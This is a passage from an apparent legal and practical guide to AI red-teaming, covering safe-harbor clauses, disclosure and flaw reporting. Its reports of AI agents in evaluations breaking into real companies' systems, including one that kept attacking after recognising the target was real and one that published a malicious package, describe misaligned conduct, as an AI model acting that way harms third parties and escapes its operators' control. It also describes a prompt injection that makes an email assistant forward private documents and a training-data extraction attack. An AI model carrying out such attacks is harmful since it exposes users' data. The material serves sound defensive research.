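Of the five texts listed after the 2024 draft, only HackerOne's AI statement clearly covers more than security. Anthropic's policy excludes red teaming of its models. The Gold Standard protects access "solely" for good-faith testing. The AI statement drops that word and requires only that testing be the purpose, so a researcher who also hopes for a publication or a reward has less reason to worry about mixed motives.

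The AI statement has two gaps. First, it protects research "reported to us while this program is active", so it may not cover an auditor who finds nothing wrong and reports nothing. She can address this by sending a short report of the negative result. Second, HackerOne tells companies that adopting a safe harbor does not change which systems their programs cover, so a company could display the AI badge while its bounty rules still exclude the model's answers. A tester who sees both the badge and the exclusion should ask the company which one applies.

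IBM's policy has most of the right parts, but its conditions fit AI badly. The usual definition requires a method designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM also requires avoiding harm to IBM, and a company could argue that an embarrassing but accurate report harms it. IBM also refuses to authorize any test that "compromises or exfiltrates data". Read literally, this excludes Test A, in which the researcher makes an assistant send out private documents, even though the documents are her own. She must also stop once she has established that a vulnerability exists, but if a prompt injection works only some of the time, she may need dozens of attempts to establish anything useful.

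Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over qualifying research, but its policy does not authorize the research or waive the company's terms. It also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This is circular, because a researcher's compliance with the CFAA may depend on whether she had authorization. HackerOne and IBM avoid this problem by authorizing the research outright. They also commit companies to speak up for the researcher if a third party takes legal action, which Anthropic's policy does not.

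Clear authorization also benefits companies. HackerOne points out that it may help distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that companies must report under privacy law.

### Who decides what good faith means

A company has understandable reasons to decide for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its staff can check the logs and respond quickly, and it doesn't want blackmailers to argue in court about what "good faith" means. Anthropic also softens its discretion by saying it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the listed rules. American courts often expect a company to use contractual discretion honestly, so "sole discretion" probably doesn't permit a decision made in obvious bad faith.

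That is little comfort to a researcher, who wants to know before she starts whether the company will keep its promise after she finds something embarrassing, when it has the strongest motive to break it. HackerOne advises that the company should not decide alone. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. This works reasonably well in software security, which has had decades to develop them, but less well in AI, where Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about basic questions such as whether to warn a company before publication and whether to release the prompts. An independent reviewer would be more useful.

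HackerOne's advice also isn't part of the text that companies adopt, and it doesn't seem to override the terms they write themselves. On May 7, 2026, HackerOne's record for Anthropic's old disclosure program listed it as covered by the Gold Standard, but the program's own rules protected only researchers who, "in our sole determination", had made a good-faith effort. A researcher could argue that the standard text should prevail, and a court might well interpret the conflict against the company that created it, but she would find out only in a legal dispute.

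### Who has adopted the 2026 framework

It is not publicly known whether any AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters in its launch announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers choose separately whether to adopt the safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment at the launch. The AI safe harbor field was empty in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's old program, but Anthropic was closing that program, so the record doesn't show whether the safe harbor covers the public bounty that replaced it.

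HackerOne puts a badge on the page of every program that adopts one of its safe harbors, so researchers can check for themselves. New programs get the Gold Standard by default, but companies have to choose the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the Gold Standard, the older of the two, in only 171 of the 590 programs visible to a researcher's account, or 29%. The count comes from the maker of an automated hacking tool, which has not published the underlying data. Some of the other 71% may still offer protection, since many companies write their own clauses.

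### How far the promise binds

A company can normally withdraw permission for future tests, but it has much more difficulty doing so for past ones, because the researcher had authorization at the time. HackerOne advises companies never to remove a safe harbor retroactively, but under some policies a researcher could lose protection between the test and the report. Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and keeps the old version in force only for vulnerabilities already disclosed. Suppose a researcher tests a system on March 1, the company narrows its policy on March 10, and she reports the flaw on March 12. She followed the rules when she ran the test, but the company could say the new ones apply. A better clause would apply the version in force on the date of the test.

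A company's promise not to sue can bind it in two ways. If the policy amounts to an offer, a researcher may accept it by following the rules, which creates a contract. Even without a contract, American courts can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on to her detriment. Both arguments are stronger if the researcher read the policy before testing, and a dated copy helps to prove that she did.

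The promise covers only the company's own systems. Both HackerOne statements warn that the adopting company can't authorize research on anyone else's systems or bind third parties. This limit matters more for AI than for an ordinary website, because one product may combine a small firm's software, another company's model and several outside tools. As with a penetration test, the researcher in Test A needs promises from both the maker of the email assistant and the model's developer.

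Prosecutors can also act without the company's support. Authorization gives the researcher a strong defense against a CFAA charge, and a promise not to report her makes an investigation less likely, but neither gives her immunity. A court can still order the company to hand over its records. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and HackerOne had already asked the department for guidance on AI. Companies also have no power to permit some outputs, such as certain illegal images.

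### Does a safe harbor shelter misuse?

Companies have a serious worry that giving up their legal claims in advance might protect someone who extracts weapons information in order to use it, or someone who publishes a jailbreak that thousands of others then copy.

The usual conditions do fairly well at excluding a person who wants to misuse the information he gets, since he isn't testing in order to fix anything and won't report what he finds. Longpre and colleagues stress that a researcher earns protection only by following the rules, which a court can check afterward. They borrow the argument that a safe harbor clause would enable no additional misuse. That is probably a little too strong, since a dishonest defendant could raise the clause in court and make the company spend time and money. But a legal safe harbor leaves the company's filters and monitoring in place, and these probably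 prevent more misuse than civil lawsuits do. Meanwhile, fear of a lawsuit may keep honest researchers from studying the same weaknesses that abusers are studying.

A rival company might also claim to be doing research while copying an AI system. The 5,000 answers in Test B could help train a competing model as well as measure discrimination. HackerOne therefore lists copying an AI system to create a competing product as conduct that may not be in good faith. That condition would not affect an auditor who only compares answers.

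The worry about publication is harder to dismiss because it concerns people who are acting honestly. The 90-day period in the 2024 draft comes from software security, where the vendor can usually fix the flaw in that time. A jailbreak may still work after 90 days, and the draft would then let the researcher publish it and keep her protection, unless publication itself broke the law. This hardly matters for a prompt that produces rude jokes, but the company is right to object when a prompt reliably produces instructions for a toxic agent.

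Some companies decide for themselves when a researcher may publish. IBM asks for a reasonable time "as defined by IBM" and recommends waiting at least 30 days after it has made a fix publicly available. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written notice, while saying that it supports their right to publish. If the company never fixes the flaw, the researcher may wait forever. A better clause sets a deadline for publishing the finding and a separate rule for the working attack. For example, the researcher could tell the public after 90 days that the safeguard fails, and how often, without giving the exact prompt. This is a compromise, because other researchers would find her result harder to check and a clever attacker might still learn something from it.

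Longpre and colleagues call for more empirical work on these trade-offs. The case for a safe harbor with conditions is good, but nobody has measured its effect on misuse.

### A weak clause and a repaired one

The following clause is invented, but companies use versions of most of its restrictions.

> We welcome responsible security research. If we decide, in our sole discretion, that you acted in good faith and obeyed this policy, our terms of service and all applicable laws, we will not take legal action against you. You may not extract data, use automated tools or disclose your findings without our written consent. We may change or withdraw this policy at any time.

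It sounds welcoming and protects almost nobody in an AI study. A repaired version could read as follows.

> (1) This policy covers good-faith research on the AI products listed below. Research means testing for any behavior that can cause harm, including security vulnerabilities, discrimination and failures of our safeguards. (2) Research is in good faith if its main purpose is to find, measure or fix such behavior, and the researcher takes reasonable care not to harm other people. Accurate criticism of our company is not harm. (3) We authorize this research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. We also permit researchers to bypass our technical measures to the extent the research requires. This policy overrides any of our other terms that conflict with it. (4) We will not sue researchers, threaten to sue them or report them to the authorities for this research, or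 for accidental breaches of this policy that they correct promptly. If anyone else takes legal action, we will confirm in writing what we authorized. (5) Researchers must use their own accounts and data, or those of people who have agreed. They may use scripts to send up to 10,000 prompts a day, and may repeat an attack as often as they need to measure its reliability. If they reach anyone else's data, they must stop, tell us and delete their copies. (6) Researchers must promptly report the flaws they find. They may publish results at any time if the results would not help an attacker, and otherwise 90 days after reporting them. If an attack still works and could cause serious harm, they must leave out the details needed to repeat it. (7) If we and a researcher disagree about good faith, an independent reviewer acceptable to both will decide, using the standard in clause 2. (8) We may change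 this policy with 30 days' notice, and may tell a researcher at any time to stop a test that endangers others. Neither step affects research already done.

Under the weak clause, the researcher in Test A has a security vulnerability to report but no dependable protection. Her prompt injection may violate the company's terms, which the clause leaves in force. She has also "extracted data", although it was her own, and the company alone decides whether to overlook this. The repaired clause permits the injection despite the terms, and lets her use her own two accounts and repeat the attack until she knows how often it works. She can publish after 90 days, but if the attack still works and could seriously harm other customers, she must leave out the exact message.

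The weak clause doesn't protect the auditor in Test B, because its first sentence covers only security flaws and discrimination isn't one. She would also need the company's consent to publish, and her script breaks the ban on automated tools. pwnkit found that 131 of the 590 HackerOne programs prohibited automation and only two expressly allowed it, although it sorted the policies by keyword and most of them probably concern ordinary software.

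The repaired clause lists discrimination, and her 5,000 prompts are within the daily limit. She doesn't have to announce the audit beforehand, so the company can't give her account special treatment. Her comparison of answers would not help an attacker, so she can publish it as soon as she has reported it. The company couldn't threaten her with $12.5 million in damages under Section 1201. But it could still close her account after 3,000 prompts, because the clause contains no technical safe harbor.

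## Tests that a company cannot authorize on its own

Even the repaired clause only waives the company's own legal claims and grants access to its own systems. Some tests involve a crime that no company can excuse, or a computer that belongs to somebody else. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments to protect tests that involve illegal content.

A company can't change the criminal law through its own rules either. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) concludes that, under German law, a developer gains no criminal safe harbor by banning abuse imagery in its terms of use. A prosecutor could even use the ban as evidence that the developer foresaw the risk.

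### Sexual abuse imagery of children

The obvious way to test whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children is to prompt it for one. If the safeguards fail, the tester has created the image. US federal law makes producing or possessing such material a serious crime, with no general exception for research.

This strictness is justified because, while most synthetic content does harm only when somebody shares it, abuse imagery does harm as soon as it exists, as Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A tester can't undo that harm by deleting the file.

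*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024), by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, analyzes the constitutional limits on prosecution. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), she explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated images but not others, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls. This distinction is of little use to testers, because they can't know which kind of image a model will return until they have it.

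In January 2026, Pfefferkorn wrote about the problem in the New York Times after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualized images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current laws don't "adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution" and that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing. According to Newser, she called for immediate hearings in Congress and a legal safe harbor for responsible testing. She compared the situation to security research, which the Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major Russian hacks. Stanford researchers had already recommended such a safe harbor, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

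These proposals mainly concern companies that test their own models. Protecting only those companies would limit how many people handle the images, but outsiders could not then check a company's claim that its safeguards work. Protecting anyone who acts in good faith would allow such checks, but offenders might claim to be researchers. That risk is more serious here than with an ordinary jailbreak because the offender would keep the images.

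Until Congress acts, an outside researcher in the United States should not attempt this test, even if a company invites her to. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders while staying within the law, but they can't fully do both here. If a model unexpectedly produces such an image during another study, the researcher should stop and ask a lawyer at once how to report it and what to do with the file. She shouldn't attach the image to a bug report, because sending it to the company could be a further offense.

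### The United Kingdom's authorized testers

British law already makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse images, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The government concluded that the law was also preventing companies from checking their safeguards. On November 12, 2025, it proposed a defense for approved testers in amendments that Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, set out in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The "authorised testers" would come from the technology industry and child protection charities, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025).

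The bill already allowed some testing of tools suspected of being made to generate abuse imagery. The amendments extended this to any technology that might be able to produce such imagery, including ordinary commercial models. They also covered extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent.

The Home Office sets out the scheme's two stages in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). First, the Secretary of State drafts regulations that create the defense, and both houses of Parliament must approve them. The Secretary of State can then authorize particular testers without another vote. An authorized tester has a defense to a list of offenses while carrying out the approved work. The government may attach conditions, charge fees to recover its costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorization. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable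 by a fine.

The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the government's collection of documents on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under section 111 of the act, ministers have been able to make the regulations since June 29. But the act itself authorizes nobody, so a charity or company has no defense until the regulations are in force and it has its own authorization. Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* was therefore premature when it appeared after the November announcement, though it also quotes Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, saying more cautiously that the change "could be a vital step". The foundation is one of the few organizations with permission to search for child sexual abuse imagery online.

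The scheme would cover the whole United Kingdom. Ministers told the House of Lords that the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department had asked for the defense to extend to them (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

Authorization in advance assures a tester before she starts that the test won't be a crime, which no company can do. But it suits a small number of trained organizations better than the wider research community. The act refers to authorized "persons", so an individual could in principle qualify, but the Home Office memorandum refers to organizations with a legitimate need to test. An artist or a graduate student would probably have to work through such an organization.

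Authorized testers would still need to deal with the company. The defense covers offenses involving obscene or abusive material. It doesn't cover unauthorized access to computers, and it doesn't stop a company from enforcing its terms or closing an account. It also wouldn't bind American prosecutors, which matters if the model runs on servers in the United States or the tester sends her results there.

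Better testing of commercial models would also address only part of the problem. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up 26,385% from the year before, which implies 13 in 2024. Tech Policy Press reports that many generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included real abuse images. An offender who runs such a model at home can avoid the safeguards that testers help companies improve.

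### Dangerous information

The answer in Test C is text about a toxic agent. Obtaining, reading and keeping such text is generally lawful in the United States, so most of the researcher's duties come from the company. The table separates these from the duties imposed by law.

| What the researcher does | Usual legal position in the United States | What company rules may add |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains the answer with a jailbreak | Probably lawful, as discussed under the CFAA and Section 1201 | A ban, unless the company has authorized jailbreaks |
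| Keeps a copy | Generally lawful | Limits in a bounty or access agreement |
| Sends it to an expert abroad | May require an export license if the information is controlled and unpublished | A ban on showing it to anyone outside the program |
| Publishes it | A crime if she intends it to help with certain violent crimes | A waiting period, or a need for consent |
| Tries it out in a laboratory | May break the laws on chemical and biological weapons | No permission under an ordinary bounty |

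Federal law forbids anyone to distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that somebody use them in a federal crime of violence, or to give them to a person they know has that intent. Because the law requires this intent or knowledge, a researcher who publishes the chatbot's answer to embarrass the company is unlikely to violate it, even if she is reckless. The company's rule against publication is justifiably stricter than the law.

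Other countries set different limits. In the United Kingdom, it can be a crime under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 merely to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and the Act now gives academic research as an example. A British researcher running Test C should therefore record the study's purpose before sending the first prompt.

In the United States, a researcher may usually possess code that exploits a vulnerability, but she needs the owner's permission to run it on someone else's computer. Jailbreaking a model to write such code carries fairly little legal risk until someone uses the code.

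A vetted program, such as the private bounties for biological risk, can authorize the jailbreak and use confidentiality rules to limit who sees a dangerous answer. Those rules also leave the company to judge how serious its own failure was, so an independent reviewer with full access would be a useful check. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind for records of cyberattacks. The company planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review in which METR, an independent evaluation organization, would see all the transcripts.

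Without such a program, the researcher in Test C can still limit the danger. She can measure how often the safeguard fails without saving every answer in full, and keep the few she needs in one encrypted file. If she doesn't know whether the chatbot's instructions would work, she doesn't have to find out, because a report only needs evidence that the model answered a request it should have refused. The company has, or can hire, experts to judge the instructions themselves.

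### Other people's systems

An AI agent under test can break into someone else's computer without anyone intending it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported on July 30 that in six of them its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations.

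Anthropic had given the models exercises in which they break into a fictional company to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The exercises used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limit on where the models could look.

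In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but this didn't make it stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package remained there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

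Meta announced a similar case on August 5. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" gave its Muse Spark model internet access during an evaluation, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that no model had escaped from a sealed environment.

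A test can go wrong even when isolation does not fail. The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The model had internet access by design in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

None of these organizations has said who is legally liable. Meta attributed the error to Irregular. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which describes its engineering practice but doesn't admit legal fault. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, written by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler for its clients, doesn't assign liability either. It advises companies to check whether their contracts entitle them to notice of an incident that starts in a vendor's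 test environment. A group of Republican state attorneys general has asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, The Straits Times reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

A criminal case over the misconfigured tests looks unlikely. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and people who believed their test was sealed off did not intend to access a real company's systems. The law is less clear if a model's reasoning showed that the target was real but nobody was reading that reasoning at the time, because courts have no settled rule on whether a model's output counts as its operator's knowledge.

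A negligence lawsuit is easier to imagine. A company that had to replace its passwords and investigate a break-in could argue that a careful evaluator would have checked the internet connection first. Anthropic lists that check, along with live monitoring, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The contract between the developer and the evaluator would partly determine how a court divided the loss between them, but neither that contract nor a safe harbor from either company would stop the victim from suing.

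### Checks before starting

A tester should first list every system her test could touch and find out who owns each one. In Test A, that means the email provider, the maker of the assistant, the model's developer and any connected tool. She should leave out any system whose owner hasn't given permission. She should also check the names of invented companies, since a real business may own the matching web address. Names ending in ".example" or ".test" are safer, because internet naming rules reserve them so that nobody can register one.

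She should use new accounts that contain only invented data. If the assistant in Test A has access to her real address book, a successful injection could make it send messages to her colleagues. The auditor in Test B faces less risk, as long as the people in her prompts are fictional.

When an agent can run code or use a network, the tester should block its internet access in a way the agent can't change, then check the block by trying to reach an outside website from the same machine. If the test needs the internet, she should allow only the addresses on her list. She should also tell the agent which systems are off limits. Anthropic thinks this alone would probably have kept its models off the internet, but it doesn't replace the block. Reading transcripts afterward is also a poor substitute. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random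 would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one.

Legal advice is most useful to a researcher before the test, while she can still change the plan. She needs it if the test might produce illegal images or controlled technical information, or reach a system in another country. A lawyer can give much better advice on a written plan that lists the systems than on the general question of whether red teaming is legal. A university's lawyers represent the university, so she should also ask whether they will defend her personally.

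Finally, she needs a written rule that ends the test at once if it reaches a system that isn't on the list, another person's data or an illegal image. A person or an automatic cutoff has to enforce the rule, since only one of Anthropic's three models stopped by itself. She should then preserve the logs and tell the owner of the affected system, who may not find out otherwise. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

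## Reporting, publishing and answering a legal threat

A researcher who has confirmed a flaw should not go on to explore how far it reaches. If the assistant in Test A reveals a password for another service, for example, trying that password would be a new test on somebody else's system. She can still repeat the original attack on her own accounts to measure how often it works.

A researcher should save the full text of every prompt and answer, including the failures, before the company changes anything. She should also record the time, the account, the model's version and any settings, and keep one copy of everything untouched. If she computes a cryptographic hash of that copy (a short string that changes if anybody alters the file) and emails the hash to a colleague, she can later show that she hasn't edited the file since.

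Safe harbor policies usually tell researchers to delete other people's personal data, but someone who expects a lawsuit generally has a duty to keep evidence. In Test A she avoids this conflict by using invented documents. If real data turns up anyway, she should note what kind it is and how many people it concerns, and replace the names with labels in her working copy. She should then tell the company and ask in writing what to do with the original. If a legal threat looks likely, she needs a lawyer's advice before she deletes anything.

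The wording of the first email matters too. In October 2022 four computer science students told FreeHour about security holes in its student timetable app. They gave the company 90 days to fix the holes and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. According to *Research Threats*, the police searched the homes of three of them. FreeHour said its lawyers had advised it to go to the police because of the mention of payment, changes to the app and "a 90 day ultimatum". The students had done roughly what security guides recommend, but FreeHour had never received such a report and took it for blackmail. A researcher should leave money out of her first message unless she is reporting through a bounty program, and should present the publication date as open to discussion.

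### What a usable report contains

In March 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, security, law and policy published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a standard AI flaw report. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarize its contents in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also include how often bad answers occur. *FLARE-AI*, by some of the same people, turns the report into an online form with up to 30 fields, six of them required.

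The researcher in Test A might fill in her report as follows. The product and results are invented, and asterisks mark the six required items.

| Field | Entry for Test A |
|---|---|
| Reporter* | Name and university email address |
| System* | Email assistant, web version 4.2, used from the United States; version of the underlying model unknown |
| Time* | March 2, 14:05 to 17:40 UTC |
| Type of flaw* | Prompt injection; an attacker could use it; no known harm so far |
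| Description* | A stranger's email can make the assistant forward the user's private documents without asking the user |
| Impact* | Loss of privacy for anyone who connects the assistant to a mailbox |
| Steps to reproduce | Connect the assistant to account 1; send the attached message from account 2; ask the assistant to summarize new mail |
| Success rate | 62 of 100 attempts; 0 of 100 with an ordinary message |
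| Policy violated | The maker's promise that the assistant asks before it shares files |
| Logs | Session numbers attached |
| Personal data | None; both accounts are the reporter's and the documents are invented |
| Other systems | Not tested; other assistants that read and send email may have the same flaw |
| Possible fix | Ask the user to confirm before sending a file to a new address |
| Disclosure | Sent to the assistant's maker and the model's developer on March 4; publication planned for June 2; nothing public yet |

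More attempts make the estimated success rate more precise. With 62 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate probably lies between 52% and 71%, above the 50% that OpenAI requires for hijacked agents. With 31 successes in 50, the proportion is the same, but the range widens to between 48% and 74%, so the company could reasonably ask for more evidence. The 100 ordinary messages show that the assistant doesn't forward documents by itself.

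Developers told Longpre and colleagues they need to know a model's version and how and from where the reporter accessed it, because one model may appear in many products. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. Recipients also said they need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will, but only Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) asked. Researchers should include these details even if the form has no field for them.

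The auditor in Test B needs to report her complete set of prompts, her method of comparison and the size of the difference. The researcher in Test C should keep the jailbreak and the dangerous answer out of the main report. She can describe the failure there and offer the details to a named member of the company's security staff through an encrypted channel.

### One report for every affected developer

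A researcher who tells one company about a jailbreak may leave other companies' customers exposed to it. Flaws often transfer between similar systems, so Longpre and Appel argue that a report should reach every developer whose system shares the flaw. They want a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports and pass them to developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The center would inform the public after a delay. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) endorses a version in which organizations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

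At present, the person who finds a flaw has to notify the other affected developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors, who have no claim on the information and might gain from it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organizations.

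One objection to sharing reports more widely is that each additional recipient could leak them. *FLARE-AI* acknowledges that a central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. Its own tool keeps no copy of a report by default, and the reporter chooses who receives it. Sharing is clearly worth the risk for a jailbreak of a few lines of text, because an attacker who learns of it can try it on every chatbot within minutes. The case for sharing is much weaker when the flaw is a mistake in one company's code, which no other developer can fix.

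*FLARE-AI* launched as a demonstration in July 2026, with automatic delivery to only a few organizations, so a researcher who uses it to write her report should send copies herself. She should contact all the developers on the same day and give them the same publication date, since one company's early fix could reveal the flaw to anyone watching. A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

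### What public bodies accept

CERT/CC comes closest to the proposed center. It takes reports about any vendor's products, can contact several vendors at once and lets reporters remain anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey allowed. It handles vulnerabilities, but has interpreted the term broadly enough to include some model behavior. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreak techniques that worked on several companies' chatbots. It is a sensible place to report the results of Test A if the assistant's maker doesn't reply, and possibly those of Test C. A finding of discrimination falls outside its scope.

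The survey examined a form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The form is for reporting security incidents, meaning harm that has already happened, and mainly serves government and critical infrastructure.

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that opened on July 14, 2026, handles software vulnerabilities and is not a place to report AI flaws. The White House (2026) describes it as a system for receiving and patching "cyber vulnerabilities". Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) explains that, under the executive order behind it, members coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check what they find and decide which to patch first. AI is involved mostly as a tool for finding them. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity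 Clearinghouse* (2026) calls the information "AI-derived", and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, likewise describes vulnerabilities that advanced models have identified.

None of these descriptions mentions jailbreaks, biased answers or other flaws in a model's behavior. An ordinary security hole in an AI company's software might qualify. But the announced participants are agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source projects, and it isn't clear whether an individual can submit anything. The confusion is understandable because, according to The Record, the intake platform was built with help from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC.

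Reporting to Gold Eagle doesn't protect a researcher from prosecution either. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the Justice Department's enforcement priorities stay the same. Congress authorized the main legal protections for sharing such information only until September 30, 2026, so participants need to check whether it has renewed them.

The auditor in Test B can't report to a public body of this kind. She can submit her results to the AI Vulnerability Database, which covers failures and harms as well as security holes, or to the AI Incident Database if the discrimination has already hurt someone. Both are public, so an entry may embarrass the company, but neither database has the authority to require a fix.

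### Agreeing a date: the ChatGPT training-data case

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, half the customary 90 days. The best-known use of the 90-day period for an AI model began on July 11, 2023. Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on another project when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if told to repeat the word "poem". His team didn't understand why until July 31, when they found that long passages of the output matched a public collection of AI training text.

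In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that ChatGPT could reveal text it had memorized during training. When they asked it to repeat a word forever, it eventually stopped and produced other text. To identify memorized passages, they compared this text with about nine terabytes of material from the internet and looked for exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorized examples, some of which contained personal information. One published example included a person's real email address and phone number.

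The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30 and published it 90 days later, on November 28. They also sent early drafts to the creators of the open models they had studied. A notice period helps less with open models, because a developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

The flaw stayed only partly secret during the 90 days. In early August several other people independently found the same trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, although they didn't realize that the output was training data. Anyone can type a prompt into a chatbot, so a researcher can't assume that she alone knows about a flaw. If she sees others using it, she has good reason to ask the company for an earlier publication date.

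OpenAI had blocked the simplest version of the attack by the time of publication. Reporters who tried it received a refusal, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But a reporter for The Decoder still had some success with a version of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which suggests that the fix was incomplete. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* traces how such attacks evolved alongside OpenAI's filtering of repeated tokens.

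*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post that accompanied the paper, distinguishes between blocking an exploit and fixing the weakness behind it. A filter can stop people from asking the model to repeat a word endlessly, but the model has still memorized its training data, and another prompt may extract it. When a company says it has fixed a flaw, the researcher should therefore ask which of the two it has done. The answer also affects what she can safely publish, since a description of the underlying weakness may help attackers long after the original prompt stops working.

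404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had also begun to warn users that this request might violate OpenAI's rules. *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat* (Chakravarti, 2023) reported that the written rules, last updated that March, didn't specifically prohibit it. The warning may have been only a crude way to stop the attack, but it made it harder for researchers and others to check whether the flaw had been fixed. A researcher who plans to retest a flaw should get permission to do so when she agrees on the publication date.

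The case shows that coordinated disclosure can work for an AI model, at least between large companies. Seven of the paper's ten authors worked wholly or partly for Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI with a large legal staff. OpenAI took no known legal action against them. A graduate student without such an employer might have worried more during the 90 days. The attack also didn't work on any other company's production model that the researchers tested, so they didn't have to coordinate dates among several developers with different repair schedules.

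### When a bounty buys silence

Many bounty programs require a researcher to promise confidentiality when she joins or submits a report. The company pays for her silence as well as the information. If she publishes without its consent, she may lose the reward, her place in the program and the safe harbor, and the company can sue her for breach of contract.

Companies have long defended confidentiality by saying that early publication helps attackers before customers are safe. Private programs for biological risk have a further reason, because the test questions may be dangerous and are useless for future tests once public. Both are good reasons for a delay, and the second may justify keeping the questions secret permanently. But neither justifies barring researchers from ever telling anyone that a safeguard failed, and Google's bounty pays researchers without requiring their silence.

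A researcher has the most room to negotiate before she hands over the details of a flaw. Individual reporters can rarely change the rules of a public bounty, but a company that invites her to a private program wants her skills and may agree to amendments. The most useful amendment is an end date for confidentiality, such as 90 days after her report, or earlier if the company fixes the flaw. She should also try to keep the right to publish a short statement that the safeguard failed, when and how often. A company worried about dangerous details could review her draft for those alone, and would lose its right to object if it didn't answer within 30 days.

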